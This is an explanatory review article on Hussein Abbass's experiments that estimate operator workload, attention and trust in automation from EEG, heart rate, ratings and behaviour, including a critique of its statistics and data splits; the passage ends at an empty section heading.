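# Hussein Abbass's experiments on measuring trust and workload in human-machine teams

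## What were the experiments trying to measure, and why not just ask the operator?

Hussein Abbass is a computer scientist and professor at the University of New South Wales's Canberra campus. Since at least 2014, he and his colleagues have run experiments on people who share a job with an automated system, including air traffic controllers, drone pilots and supervisors of simulated robot swarms. They record brain activity, heart rate, ratings and decisions, and try to estimate from these how hard the work is, where the person's attention is going and how much they trust the machine, all while the person is still working. The long-term plan is a machine that takes on more of the job, or hands some of it back, based on those estimates.

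Abbass was born in Cairo and joined the university in 2000. The engineering association IEEE made him a fellow in 2020 for work on evolutionary learning and optimisation, and his collaborators supply much of the expertise in other fields, such as psychology. Anna Ma-Wyatt is a psychologist at the University of Adelaide. Justin Fidock works for the Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, as do Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid, who wrote the opening chapter of *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* (2018) with Abbass. UNSW reported that controllers handled simulated traffic with sensors on their scalps at the experimental centre of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, in Brétigny, France. The Australian Army and US Army bodies each paid for part of the later work.

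Abbass calls his goal "cognitive-cyber symbiosis", or CoCyS (pronounced "cookies"). He told his university's magazine that people usually picture the human and the machine as separate components, whereas he wanted "to see the two morphing into one". *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a network whose nodes are humans and computers, all treated as computing machines that communicate smoothly and naturally. The paper traces the idea to adaptive automation. When a machine does a whole task and the person only watches for faults, the person's performance soon drops, so engineers began to hand back small manual tasks from time to time. The right time to do this depends on the person's state. Abbass's slides, *On TRUST in Humans and Machines*, show the resulting loop: collect data from the person and the surroundings, extract features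 from the signals, translate the features into mental and environmental states, and choose an action. Translating features into mental states is the hard part, because no sensor measures a mental state directly.

### Workload, attention, awareness and trust

*Quantifying and Predicting Human Performance for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2018 research plan by Ma-Wyatt, Fidock and Abbass, gives the example of one person remotely supervising a group of ground vehicles that deliver supplies around a city. The supervisor follows the group on a screen, occasionally gives high-level guidance, and uses a control device to keep a vehicle out of a danger zone that other vehicles have detected.

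Cognitive workload is the share of the supervisor's limited mental capacity that this job takes up. It is not the same as the job's difficulty. In *Electroencephalographic Workload Indicators During Teleoperation of an Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues (2020) describe two operators with the same task, one of whom finds a good strategy while the other gets discouraged and fails. Long hours also drain capacity, even when the task gets no harder. Errors become more likely when workload nears the supervisor's limit, and also when it is so low that the supervisor is bored and easily distracted.

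Attention is where the operator directs that capacity, such as to one vehicle or one part of the screen. Situation awareness is the understanding of events that should result. A supervisor with good situation awareness knows that the third vehicle has stopped, understands that rubble is blocking the street, and foresees that the two vehicles behind it will bunch up. A supervisor who concentrates on a single video feed can miss what is happening elsewhere.

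In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Most later researchers adopt this definition. It separates trust from reliance, which is behaviour, such as leaving the vehicles on the route that the software chose. Trust calibration means matching trust to what the machine can do, and people can trust a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call this misuse and contrast it with disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them.

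Abbass has sometimes used the word "trust" more strictly. In the 2015 paper, he and his co-authors hold that a person can have confidence in, but cannot trust, a machine that has no concept of trust itself, though they acknowledge that other researchers see it differently. Lee and See's definition doesn't require the machine to have such a concept. It is also more useful to an experimenter because it treats trust as something in the person's mind, which a questionnaire may be able to measure.

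### Trust without reliance, and the reverse

An operator's reliance on a machine is easy to measure, because a computer can log every decision, but reliance often does not reveal trust. According to Lee and See, this is because beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour only if circumstances allow.

Suppose the supervisor trusts the route-planning software completely, but a vehicle is ten seconds from the danger zone and calling up a new route takes twenty. The supervisor steers by hand. Lee and See mention that operators may trust automation and intend to use it but not have time to engage it, or that engaging it may not be worth the effort. Self-confidence can also lead supervisors to steer by hand if they trust the software fairly well but trust their own driving more.

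Now suppose the supervisor doubts the software, but four vehicles need a decision at once. The supervisor has no time to check every route, so accepts them all. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) warn in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of thirty trust measures, that busy people may default to the machine because they have no mental capacity to spare. An experimenter who counts acceptances will then report high trust. This confound is a problem for Abbass's purposes because overloaded operators are the people an adaptive machine should help most.

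The evidence on how often stated trust and behaviour diverge is mixed. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some work in which the two were closely linked. It also cites Wiegmann and colleagues, who found that participants' estimates of an aid's reliability did not track their use of it, and Schmitt and colleagues, who saw a gap between trust and behaviour among users of a conversational bot and named it the "trust reliance paradox".

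### What ratings and behaviour miss

The best-known questionnaire for asking operators about their workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After the task, they score mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, and the weighted mean of the six scores is the workload. By then they may not remember how the work felt at each stage. They also have to give one set of answers for the whole task, even if they were idle for forty minutes and frantic for two. In *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018) rule out the questionnaire for any machine that has to adapt in real time.

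The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) deals with the memory problem. The experimenter freezes the simulation at intervals, and the person rates their workload at that moment from 1 (low) to 7 (high). This tracks workload as it changes, but it interrupts the work, and a real convoy can't be frozen the way a simulation can.

Trust questionnaires involve the same trade-off. The most cited one, the Checklist for Trust, has twelve items, so researchers usually give it after a block of trials or at the very end. Kohn and colleagues report that it is less sensitive than some alternatives and that its scores skew positive. With the simplest measures, participants report only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same, which they can do dozens of times in a block. The timing matters because trust changes over time. According to Lee and See, a fault affects trust along an exponential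 curve, most strongly at first and then less over time, and trust also recovers gradually. A single score at the end of a session doesn't capture these changes. Frequent questions, however, interrupt the task and make people conscious of trust they might not otherwise have thought about.

Researchers can measure behaviour without questioning the operator, but it is hard to interpret. Accuracy reflects the combined performance of person and machine, and a supervisor who ignores the software can still route every vehicle correctly. Accuracy can also hide a rising workload, because a person who tries harder can keep it steady for some time while spare capacity runs out. Acceptance of advice varies with workload, and also with risk, because people rely on their own judgement when the stakes are high. Researchers treat a quick decision to accept advice as a sign of trust, but they also treat a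 slow reaction to an alarm as one, on the reasoning that the person had stopped watching. Kohn and colleagues call the evidence for using alarm reactions this way mixed.

Heart rate tends to rise with mental load, but Hussein and colleagues point out that it also responds to other kinds of load, and responds slowly. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, compare two earlier trust experiments where this may have affected the results. Tenhundfeld and colleagues put people in a self-driving golf cart and found little agreement between their ratings, their behaviour and their heart rate, which the team measured over the twenty seconds after an incident. De Visser and colleagues tracked people's eyes in a car with automated parking and found that the measures agreed, with people spending longer watching the system that they said they trusted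 less. Stites and colleagues suggest that the results differed because eye movements register in real time and have an obvious link to attention, whereas heart rate may reflect stress or workload more than trust.

Eye trackers also record blinks and pupil size, which researchers have used to estimate workload. Gaze data can show that the supervisor looked at the stopped vehicle, but not whether the supervisor understood why it had stopped.

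### From a scalp voltage to a frequency band

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The raw signal mixes overlapping rhythms of many speeds with much larger signals from blinks and head movements. In a 2020 experiment by Fernandez Rojas and colleagues, sixteen people steered a simulated drone that guided four ground vehicles. They wore a low-cost wireless EEG headset with 14 channels, each sampled 128 times a second.

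The researchers first subtracted each channel's resting level and filtered out everything slower than 2 cycles per second (Hz) or faster than 43. They manually deleted spikes caused by electrode movement. An algorithm then split the recording into statistically independent components and removed those that looked like eye movements. The researchers cut the remaining signal into ten-second windows, each overlapping the next by half, and faded each window out at its edges so that the cuts would not create false rhythms.

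A Fourier transform then expresses each window as a sum of pure waves. If X(f) is the size of the wave at frequency f, the power at that frequency is proportional to |X(f)|². Theta power is the average power from 4 to 8 Hz, alpha power is the average from 8 to 12 Hz, and beta power is the average from 12 to 30 Hz. EEG power falls with frequency whatever the person is doing, so the researchers normalised each band against a baseline recording. Three bands on 14 channels give 42 numbers per window.

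Each of those numbers can change for more than one reason. Theta power rises as a task gets harder and loads working memory, but in the studies that Fernandez Rojas and colleagues collect, it also rises as people become less alert. Alpha power falls as difficulty increases and rises when people relax, shut their eyes or tire. Beta power rises with workload, concentration and visual attention. Hussein and colleagues describe a driving simulator experiment in which mental fatigue alone raised theta and alpha over several regions of the scalp and lowered beta. An experimenter who makes a task harder and sees theta rise learns something about how difficulty affects theta, but a machine monitoring a supervisor at three in the morning has to infer the cause from the signal. If theta rises, the cause may be overload or drowsiness, which call for opposite responses.

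Ratios between bands help somewhat. The task load index divides theta by alpha. If a harder task doubled theta and halved alpha, the index would quadruple, while fatigue that doubled both would leave it unchanged. Another ratio, beta/(alpha + theta), is called the engagement index. Scalp location also helps, because workload affects theta most clearly at the front of the head and alpha further back. But the underlying findings are too inconsistent for a ratio to be conclusive. Some of the studies that the group cites link low vigilance to a rise in alpha, while another describes a drowsy state in which alpha falls. Trust is even harder to measure. Stites and colleagues note that no known EEG response is specific to trust in automation, so researchers have to look for its influence on responses that have other functions.

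### Five criteria for a usable measure

The 2018 plan sets out what a measure would need in order to serve a machine that adapts during the work:

1. It does not interfere with the operator's performance.
2. It provides a continuous stream of data, fine enough in time for the automation to step in when a risk appears.
3. It is sensitive to changes in the mental states that matter for the task.
4. It has a high time resolution, so that it detects a change quickly.
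5. It works in any posture and orientation, so that the operator can move freely without loss of data.

The first criterion excludes ATWIT, and the second excludes every questionnaire given only at the end. Ma-Wyatt and colleagues consider heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature normally too slow. They judge that EEG and eye tracking satisfy all five criteria, especially now that a helmet can hold the sensors, but say that consistent performance in naturalistic settings "still remains a challenge".

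The group's own experiments suggest that judgement is generous. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers asked participants to stay as still as possible because muscle movement contaminates EEG, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth criterion. The fourth criterion fits the raw trace better than the band power the researchers calculate from it. They use ten-second windows that overlap by half, so a new estimate arrives every five seconds and describes the previous ten. The criteria also require a measure to be sensitive to the state of interest but do not require it to be insensitive to other states, so a signal that responded equally to overload and fatigue could meet all five.

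Ma-Wyatt and colleagues' plan still includes interviews about how people reached their decisions, along with observation and task analysis, to supplement the sensors and help validate them. Validation needs an outside standard, because researchers can treat a brain signal as a measure of workload only if it agrees with a measure they already accept, which is often a rating.

The group also addresses the weakness of single sensors by combining them. In their review *Multimodal Fusion for Objective Assessment of Cognitive Workload* (2021, first published online in 2019), Debie, Fernandez Rojas and colleagues acknowledge that some studies estimate workload well from one kind of sensor. But they argue that those studies took place in controlled settings, and that outside the laboratory data arrive late, corrupted or not at all. A system that combines EEG, an electrocardiogram (the heart's electrical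 trace) and eye tracking can keep working when one of them fails, as combined sensors already do in wireless networks.

This argument for combining sensors is mainly about missing data. Combining them can also resolve ambiguity if the sensors are ambiguous in different ways. A rise in theta might mean overload or drowsiness, and drooping eyelids would help tell which. A faster pulse might mean mental effort or climbing stairs, and theta could help distinguish those. Sensors that all respond to general arousal would only provide the same information. Debie and colleagues found considerable progress in the accuracy of workload estimates, but judged that the methods as a whole still did not perform well enough in real-world use.

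## Can brain signals show how hard an operator is working?

Abbass's group started with a task much simpler than air traffic control. In *Visual and auditory reaction time for air traffic controllers*, Abbass, Tang and colleagues (2014) gave five controllers an attention test in which the digits 1 and 2 appeared on a screen or came from a loudspeaker, at about two digits per second. The controllers had to click a mouse for every 1 and ignore every 2. All five were men, with an average of 18 years' experience. The researchers considered themselves fortunate to have five, since controllers are scarce and expensive to recruit.

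The test lasted six minutes, split into twelve half-minute blocks, and the researchers analysed the middle ten. They varied the load by changing the share of digits that were targets (1s). In five blocks, half of the digits were targets. In the others, the share was 80% or 20%, and in two of those, the share was 80% for one sense and 20% for the other. Nineteen electrodes recorded EEG throughout. The researchers calculated seven measures per electrode, 133 in all, and correlated each with the controllers' performance.

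Theta power at the front of the head correlated with correct responses to visual targets (0.60 to 0.62) and with misses, where the controller failed to click (0.68 to 0.69). Alpha power at two electrodes on the midline correlated strongly with misses only (0.61 and 0.66), so Abbass and colleagues suggested that alpha might reveal a mistake. No EEG measure correlated strongly with performance on the spoken digits. The group also tested an older proposal that frequency bands much narrower than usual would show more. The maps of scalp activity looked slightly different at finer resolutions, but the correlations were identical.

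Theta rose with both hits and misses, which is odd because every target ends in one or the other, so a measure that rises with the hit rate has to fall with the miss rate. Both correlations can be positive if the researchers used counts instead of rates. A block with 80% visual targets has four times as many as a block with 20%, so it can produce more hits and more misses, and theta may have followed the number of targets. That would still be a kind of load, but a measure of load in general should have followed the spoken targets about as well, and no measure did.

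Five people is also a very small sample. The group kept only correlations with a p-value below 0.001, which should exclude most flukes even among 133 measures. But that calculation assumes independent data points, and ten blocks from one person are not independent. With only five independent points, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to pass even the usual 5% threshold. Skull thickness and age also affect EEG power, as the group acknowledges. If a controller with naturally high theta also clicked more often, the pooled data would show a correlation unrelated to load. The scalp maps looked the same in every block, which fits differences between people better than changes in load, although a map can keep its shape while the overall level rises.

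### A drone, four ground vehicles and a bad data link

The 2020 drone experiment by Fernandez Rojas and colleagues used more people and a more realistic task, whose difficulty the researchers controlled directly. Sixteen participants, aged 22 to 50, each used the drone to lead the ground vehicles to a destination that only the participant knew. The vehicles kept themselves in a box formation. The participant watched a map, live video from the drone and a panel of speeds, positions and headings.

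To raise the workload, the researchers delayed this information by 1 or 9 seconds and dropped video frames and vehicle data at a rate of 1 or 9 frames per second. Each participant flew the drone twice under each of the four combinations of delay and drop rate, for four minutes at a time, and rated their workload on the ATWIT scale. A sensor in the mouse measured their heart rate.

| Delay | Data loss | Mean ATWIT rating (1–7) | Mean heart rate (beats per minute) |
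|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 4.4 | 72.5 |
| High | Low | 4.7 | 73.8 |
| Low | High | 5.0 | 78.9 |
| High | High | 5.9 | 83.7 |

The four conditions ranked in the same order by ratings and by heart rate, and both measures rose more with data loss than with delay. Because four conditions make six pairs, the researchers divided the usual 5% threshold by six and required a p-value below 0.0083. By that standard, only the best and worst links differed significantly on either measure. The manipulation therefore changed workload between those two extremes, but it is uncertain whether the two middle conditions were different levels of workload.

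### From 42 numbers to a guess about the condition

The researchers wanted to know which of the 42 band-power numbers from each EEG window distinguished the four conditions. They ranked them by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For an EEG feature X and a condition Y, it is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))],

summed over all combinations of values. It is zero if the feature is unrelated to the condition. The version they used, joint mutual information, scores features in combination, so a feature that only repeats what another already provides gains little.

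This gave sixteen different rankings, one per participant. To find a common set, the researchers scored the top ten features in each ranking, from 1 point for first place down to 0.1 for tenth in steps of 0.1, and added up each feature's points. Theta at the right temporal electrode, for example, came first for one participant and seventh for another, for a total of 1.4. Beta at the left temporal electrode had the highest total.

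The researchers then used a standard algorithm, linear discriminant analysis, to predict the condition from the features. It scores each condition with a weighted sum of the features and picks the condition with the highest score. It sets the weights to make the differences between the conditions' averages large relative to the scatter within each condition. The researchers trained it on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

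| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Theta/alpha (task load index) | 49.1% |
| Alpha | 53.1% |
| Theta/beta | 55.5% |
| Beta/(alpha + theta) (engagement index) | 56.4% |
| Theta | 60.3% |
| Beta | 69.9% |
| 19 shared features | 82.8% |
| 18 features chosen for each person | 85.4% |

All of these results are well above chance. The ratios did worse than theta or beta alone, even though earlier researchers had designed them to track workload or engagement. A ratio discards information about the size of each band, whereas the algorithm can weigh the bands separately. The shared features did nearly as well as those chosen for each person. Two other ranking methods gave similar results.

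Although the participants shared some features, the researchers appear to have trained and tested the classifier on each participant's own recordings. If so, the shared features suggest which electrodes and frequency bands to look at in a new operator, but the machine would still need examples of that operator's signals under low and high load before it could classify them.

### Did the test data overlap with the training data?

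The 82.8% depends on how the researchers divided the data, which the paper does not state. If each ten-second window starts five seconds after the last, a four-minute run contains (240 − 10)/5 + 1 = 47 windows. Two runs give 94 windows per person in each condition, minus any the researchers removed.

Suppose they assigned windows to the training and test sets at random. A test window from seconds 100 to 110 shares its first half with the window before it and its second half with the window after. The chance that both neighbours are also in the test set is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The other 91% of the time, at least half of the test window's signal is also in the training data. This includes the 49% of cases where both neighbours are in the training set, so the algorithm has already trained on all of the window's signal. The paper describes the ten-fold cross-validation within the training set as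 a random division, which makes a random split of the whole dataset more likely.

Removing the overlap would not fully solve this. EEG drifts as electrodes dry, a headset slips or a person tires, so windows a minute apart resemble each other more than windows from different runs. An algorithm can learn to recognise the run instead of the workload. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) shows that this can produce high accuracy in many kinds of EEG task, and advises researchers never to put parts of the same continuous, single-label recording in both the training and test sets. In *Real or Virtual?* (2021), an algorithm used EEG to tell which kind of object a person was attending to in augmented reality. Its mean accuracy was 92.9%, but fell to 66.4% when it was tested only on the last 30% of trials, much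 as a working system would have to classify signals recorded after its training.

The effect is sometimes small. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compared shuffled and consecutive blocks across 23 tasks using fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen in the brain with light. Mean accuracy fell only from 59.9% to 58.6%. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020) defends a disputed EEG dataset in which drift contributed little. But it also argues that drift matters more when researchers train a separate classifier for each person, as Fernandez Rojas and colleagues seem to have done.

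A similar human-swarm experiment suggests what could happen under a stricter test. In *Using Physiological Information to Classify Task Difficulty in Human-Swarm Interaction*, Distefano, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) recorded EEG from about ten students who directed groups of air and ground robots at three levels of difficulty. When the researchers pooled everyone's data and split it at random, a neural network identified the level 83.8% of the time and a simpler algorithm 71.6%. When they tested on a person whose data they had left out of training, accuracy fell to 42.2% for the neural network and 50.1% for the simpler algorithm, against 33% for guessing. Differences between people's brains caused some of that fall and leakage may have caused some too, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

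The 2020 design would allow a better test. Each participant flew each condition twice, so the researchers could train a model on the first run and test it on the second. If accuracy stayed near 80%, leakage would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### What was the EEG responding to?

Even if the EEG recordings split cleanly by condition, that would not show that workload caused the difference, because the video also stuttered when data loss was high. The brain's visual areas respond to what is on the screen, so an algorithm could distinguish smooth video from jerky video without detecting effort. Fernandez Rojas and colleagues could have checked this by having participants watch the degraded video without flying.

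Some of the signal may also come from muscles. Eight of the 19 shared features are beta power, including five of the top seven. The first and fourth come from electrodes just above the ears, over the muscle that closes the jaw. Muscle activity is strongest at higher frequencies, and the researchers extended beta to 35 Hz for this part of the analysis. Someone struggling with a nine-second delay may clench their teeth, and the group reports no separate check for jaw tension. A clenched jaw might still indicate workload in a quiet laboratory, but it would be a poor indicator for air traffic controllers, who talk to pilots all day.

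The researchers also concluded that EEG was more sensitive than ratings or heart rate, because it separated three of the six pairs of conditions while the others separated one each. All three pairs involve the worst link. This comparison favours EEG, because the group had picked the 19 features that best distinguished those conditions in the same people. Even among 42 columns of random numbers, the 19 that differ most between conditions will tend to differ in a later test on the same data. The selection was only partly circular, because the ranking did not consider whether a feature rose or fell, whereas the later test required a change in a consistent direction across participants. But ratings and heart rate did not have this advantage, and each narrowly missed separating a second pair, with p-values of 0.011 and 0.010 against the threshold of 0.0083.

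The paper also has some numerical inconsistencies. The accuracy for the 19 features is 82.83% in the results but 82.23% in the abstract. Beta's accuracy is 75.99% in one passage but 69.89% in the table and a later passage. The ATWIT ratings for the worst link have a mean of 5.9 and a standard deviation of 2.4, which is about the largest spread possible on a scale from 1 to 7. Sixteen people would produce those figures if thirteen answered 7 and three answered 1. None of these problems would overturn the main result, but the last casts some doubt on the ratings the group used to validate its conditions.

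Fernandez Rojas and colleagues call the study exploratory. They acknowledge that their 14 electrodes covered too little of the scalp to reveal much about other regions, and that they analysed each sensor separately when combining sensors might have worked better. They also warn that differences in tasks, equipment and algorithms make their results hard to compare with those of other studies. *Machine Learning Performance in EEG-based Mental Workload Classification across Task Types* (2025), a systematic review, notes that the field still has no standard benchmark task.

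### Workload or lost awareness?

The year before, the same eight researchers had used a similar simulation to study situation awareness. In *Encephalographic Assessment of Situation Awareness in Teleoperation of Human-Swarm Teaming*, Fernandez Rojas, Debie and colleagues (2019) found that when the quality of information fell, participants felt less aware of the situation and their theta, alpha and beta power all rose. The 2020 paper cites this study but does not report whether the two shared participants, so they may not be independent evidence.

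These EEG changes are hard to interpret because a bad data link both makes the job harder and leaves the operator less informed, and either effect could cause them. The rise in alpha fits lower alertness better than higher workload, but the rise in beta fits higher workload better. Movement or muscle tension could also explain part of the rise in all three bands.

Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tried to separate situation awareness from workload statistically. They recorded EEG from 29 people who did several control tasks at once at three levels of difficulty, or only monitored the automation. They froze the task to ask participants what was happening, and collected workload ratings. The engagement index predicted situation awareness even after they accounted for workload, difficulty and performance. Awareness was about half as high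 during monitoring as during active work, and EEG distinguished the two conditions with 76% accuracy. These results support the idea that EEG contains information about awareness, including in the supervisory role that Abbass wants to monitor.

But the direction of an effect can change between studies. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness*, found that among thirty people doing a screen-monitoring task, those who reported higher workload had lower frontal theta, the opposite of the usual pattern. The researchers compared people with one another and did not vary the workload. Theta could rise when a person works harder and still be lower in people who find the task hard, perhaps because they put in less effort or differ in some unrelated way. A machine that compared a new operator's theta with other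 people's average could therefore get that operator's workload wrong.

### Pupils, changing swarms and later work

EEG is also worth the trouble of wearing only if it improves the estimate. Aygun, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Methods for Cognitive Workload Estimation for Assistive Robots*, analysed data from a driving simulator in which people also answered questions and braked for vehicles that suddenly appeared. Eye data, mainly pupil size, distinguished two levels of workload with 80.5% accuracy. Combining eye data with EEG gave 77.1% at best. This suggests that more sensors don't necessarily give a better estimate, at least when all of them are working. However, the EEG came from only eight electrodes, and pupils also respond to light, which is much easier to control in a simulator than in a vehicle.

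Workload may also depend on what the operator was doing a moment ago. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms in which one drone vanished. Participants reported its colour and rated their workload. After a swarm shrank by two drones, ratings tended to stay higher than when it had been at the smaller size all along, and after it grew by two, they tended to stay lower. The effect disappeared when the swarm changed by eight or more drones. Hunt and colleagues did not record EEG, but their results suggest that the condition labels used to train an algorithm only approximate workload, because two periods with the same label can involve different workloads if one follows a harder task.

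Since 2021, Abbass's group has published reviews on this subject but apparently no new EEG experiment on workload. *Characterization of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2022 review by Hussein, Abbass and others, concludes that each physiological measure has its own bias and is unlikely to be useful alone in general situations. Abbass's publication list, which runs into 2026, includes later papers on guiding swarms and teaching machines, but none whose title indicates a follow-up to the 2020 study. Other researchers can't easily redo the 2020 analysis because the funder's confidentiality requirements keep the data out of the public domain. They have to ask Abbass for the recordings.

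## What makes operators trust a machine, and does trust show in behaviour or in the brain?

Operators with spare capacity can still accept bad advice if they trust a machine too much. Abbass's group studied this mainly through the doctoral work of Aya Hussein, who completed a PhD in computer science at UNSW Canberra in 2020. In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), Hussein and Abbass cite a meta-analysis in which a robot's performance affected trust more than any other factor. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory test with help from an automated aid, and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Participants also showed outcome bias, judging decisions by how they turned out.

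Whether trust affects behaviour also matters for adaptive machines. If trust causes operators to rely on a machine, the machine could reduce over-reliance by lowering their trust, but this might have no effect if trust and reliance are only correlated.

### Does trust explain why people rely on reliable machines?

In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) had 32 people supervise a swarm of drones on foraging missions. The drones sensed possible targets, and the swarm recommended whether to collect each one. The researchers varied how often the recommendations were right and tracked participants' trust and decisions.

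They then used mediation analysis, which splits the effect of reliability on reliance into a part that goes through trust and a part that doesn't. It needs two equations:

T = i₁ + aR + e₁

B = i₂ + c′R + bT + e₂

R is the swarm's reliability, T is trust and B is the reliance rate. The i terms are constants and the e terms are errors. In the first equation, a is the estimate of how much trust changes with reliability. In the second, b is the estimate of how much reliance changes with trust when reliability stays the same, and c′ is the estimate of how much reliance changes with reliability when trust stays the same. The effect of reliability on reliance through trust is a × b.

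Suppose switching from a poor swarm to a good one raises trust by 2 points on a ten-point scale and reliance by 14 percentage points. Suppose also that, at a given level of reliability, each extra point of trust goes with 5 percentage points more reliance. Trust then accounts for 2 × 5 = 10 of the 14 percentage points, and the other 4 are the direct effect of the switch. Hussein and colleagues used a within-subject version of this analysis, which compares people with themselves under different conditions, so a participant who accepts nearly all advice doesn't distort the result.

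The effect through trust was statistically significant. Hussein and colleagues conclude that trust is more than a by-product of the interaction and can predict reliance. But this doesn't prove that trust causes reliance. The researchers controlled reliability, so they can say that it changed both trust and behaviour. They only measured trust, so b, the link from trust to reliance, is still a correlation. A participant who notices three bad recommendations in a row might report less trust and also start rejecting advice, without the first causing the second. Reliance could also increase trust in the swarm, if people who accept more advice see more of it work out.

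A better test would change trust while the machine's reliability stays the same. *Towards Trust-Aware Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2020 review of computational trust models by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, describes an experiment that came close, in which Clare tried to raise or lower people's initial trust in software that scheduled several unmanned vehicles. Overall, performance did not differ between the groups, and people with lowered trust made more errors. Among frequent video gamers, those with lowered trust performed better than those with raised trust, perhaps because they had the capacity to intervene more often. This suggests trust can affect what people do, but the result comes from one subgroup, and performance is only an indirect sign of reliance.

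In other experiments, reliance changed but trust did not. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' use of the aid rose and fell with its reliability, but trust did not differ between the groups at any point. Hussein and colleagues' review also cites experiments in which people relied on automation less when the risk was high, although their trust was the same. Trust is probably one of several causes of reliance, and its importance seems to vary with the task.

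### Which errors does the operator catch?

A reliance rate counts good and bad decisions to accept advice together. There are four possible outcomes:

| Operator's decision | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Correct acceptance: the team benefits from the advice | Incorrect acceptance: the swarm's error goes through |
| Reject | Incorrect rejection: the team loses good advice | Correct rejection: the operator catches the error |

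In the mediation experiment, higher reliability increased the rate of correct acceptances, reduced the rate of correct rejections, and had no significant effect on response time. The fall in correct rejections is informative if the rate means the share of wrong recommendations that people rejected. If it means the share of all recommendations, it would fall automatically, because a more reliable swarm gives less wrong advice.

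This can be sensible and is not necessarily complacency. For example, a participant might see a warning sign that is three times as common when the advice is wrong as when it is right. If the swarm is right 60% of the time, the odds that this recommendation is wrong are (40 × 3) to 60, or 2 to 1, so the participant should reject it. If the swarm is right 90% of the time, the odds are (10 × 3) to 90, or 1 to 3, so the participant should accept it. The participant will make fewer mistakes overall this way, but will let through some errors that they would have caught with a worse swarm. This is a problem if the operator is there to stop rare, serious errors.

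A second experiment, reported in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), suggests that the source of trust matters. In it, 32 people did swarm tasks under different levels of reliability and transparency (how much the swarm revealed about its workings). Trust was associated with more reliance and faster responses, whether it came from reliability or transparency. But trust based on reliability was associated with fewer correct rejections, and trust based on transparency with more.

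People who simply become readier to accept advice will accept more bad advice as well as more good, which fits the pattern for reliability. To accept more advice overall and still catch more errors, people have to get better at telling good advice from bad. Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency is a necessary design requirement when people are involved in a swarm's decisions, especially when the swarm is very reliable. Calling it necessary is a strong claim to base on a correlation, since participants who understood the display well may have both trusted the swarm more and spotted more errors. The two experiments also had the same number of participants and similar tasks, and if they used the same people, the second is not independent support for the first.

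More information doesn't always improve decisions, either, even when it raises trust. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) had 120 people direct a simulated drone swarm and decide whether low-quality images showed casualties. Those who could send a drone back for a better picture, which took time, trusted the swarm more and reported a higher workload, but did not correctly identify significantly more casualties. This doesn't contradict the transparency result, because a sharper picture of a casualty is different from an explanation of the swarm's advice.

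### Simulating how trust changes

Speed can matter as much as accuracy when a mission has a time limit. In *A System Dynamics Model for Human Trust in Automation* (2019), Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass built a simulation in which an automated aid's speed and reliability both affect people's trust in it. Trust affects how often people rely on the aid, which in turn affects how many targets the team collects. The model also includes each person's trade-off between speed and accuracy.

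A simplified equation, which is not the researchers' own, shows the idea:

Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + k[wS + (1 − w)A − Tₜ]

S and A are the aid's speed and accuracy, w is how much the person cares about speed, and k is how quickly trust adjusts. If an aid is fast but inaccurate, with S = 0.9 and A = 0.5, trust will gradually move towards 0.82 for someone who mostly values speed (w = 0.8) and towards 0.58 for someone who mostly values accuracy (w = 0.2). If k is small, trust lags well behind the aid's current performance. Hussein and colleagues call this lag inertia in their review.

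The researchers calibrated and evaluated their model with data from 33 people who used an automated aid to supervise a foraging swarm. The model closely reproduced and predicted how often people relied on the aid and how many targets they collected. This is useful evidence about behaviour on that task but weaker evidence about trust, because any running record of the aid's performance might predict reliance equally well, whether or not it matched what people felt.

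In their review, Hussein and colleagues separate offline models, whose settings are all fixed in advance, from online models, which also use data that arrive during the task. Offline models help designers compare systems before they build them. An adaptive machine needs an online model, because two operators who see the same performance can trust it to different degrees. The live data could be the operator's interventions or brain signals.

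### An investment game with ten players

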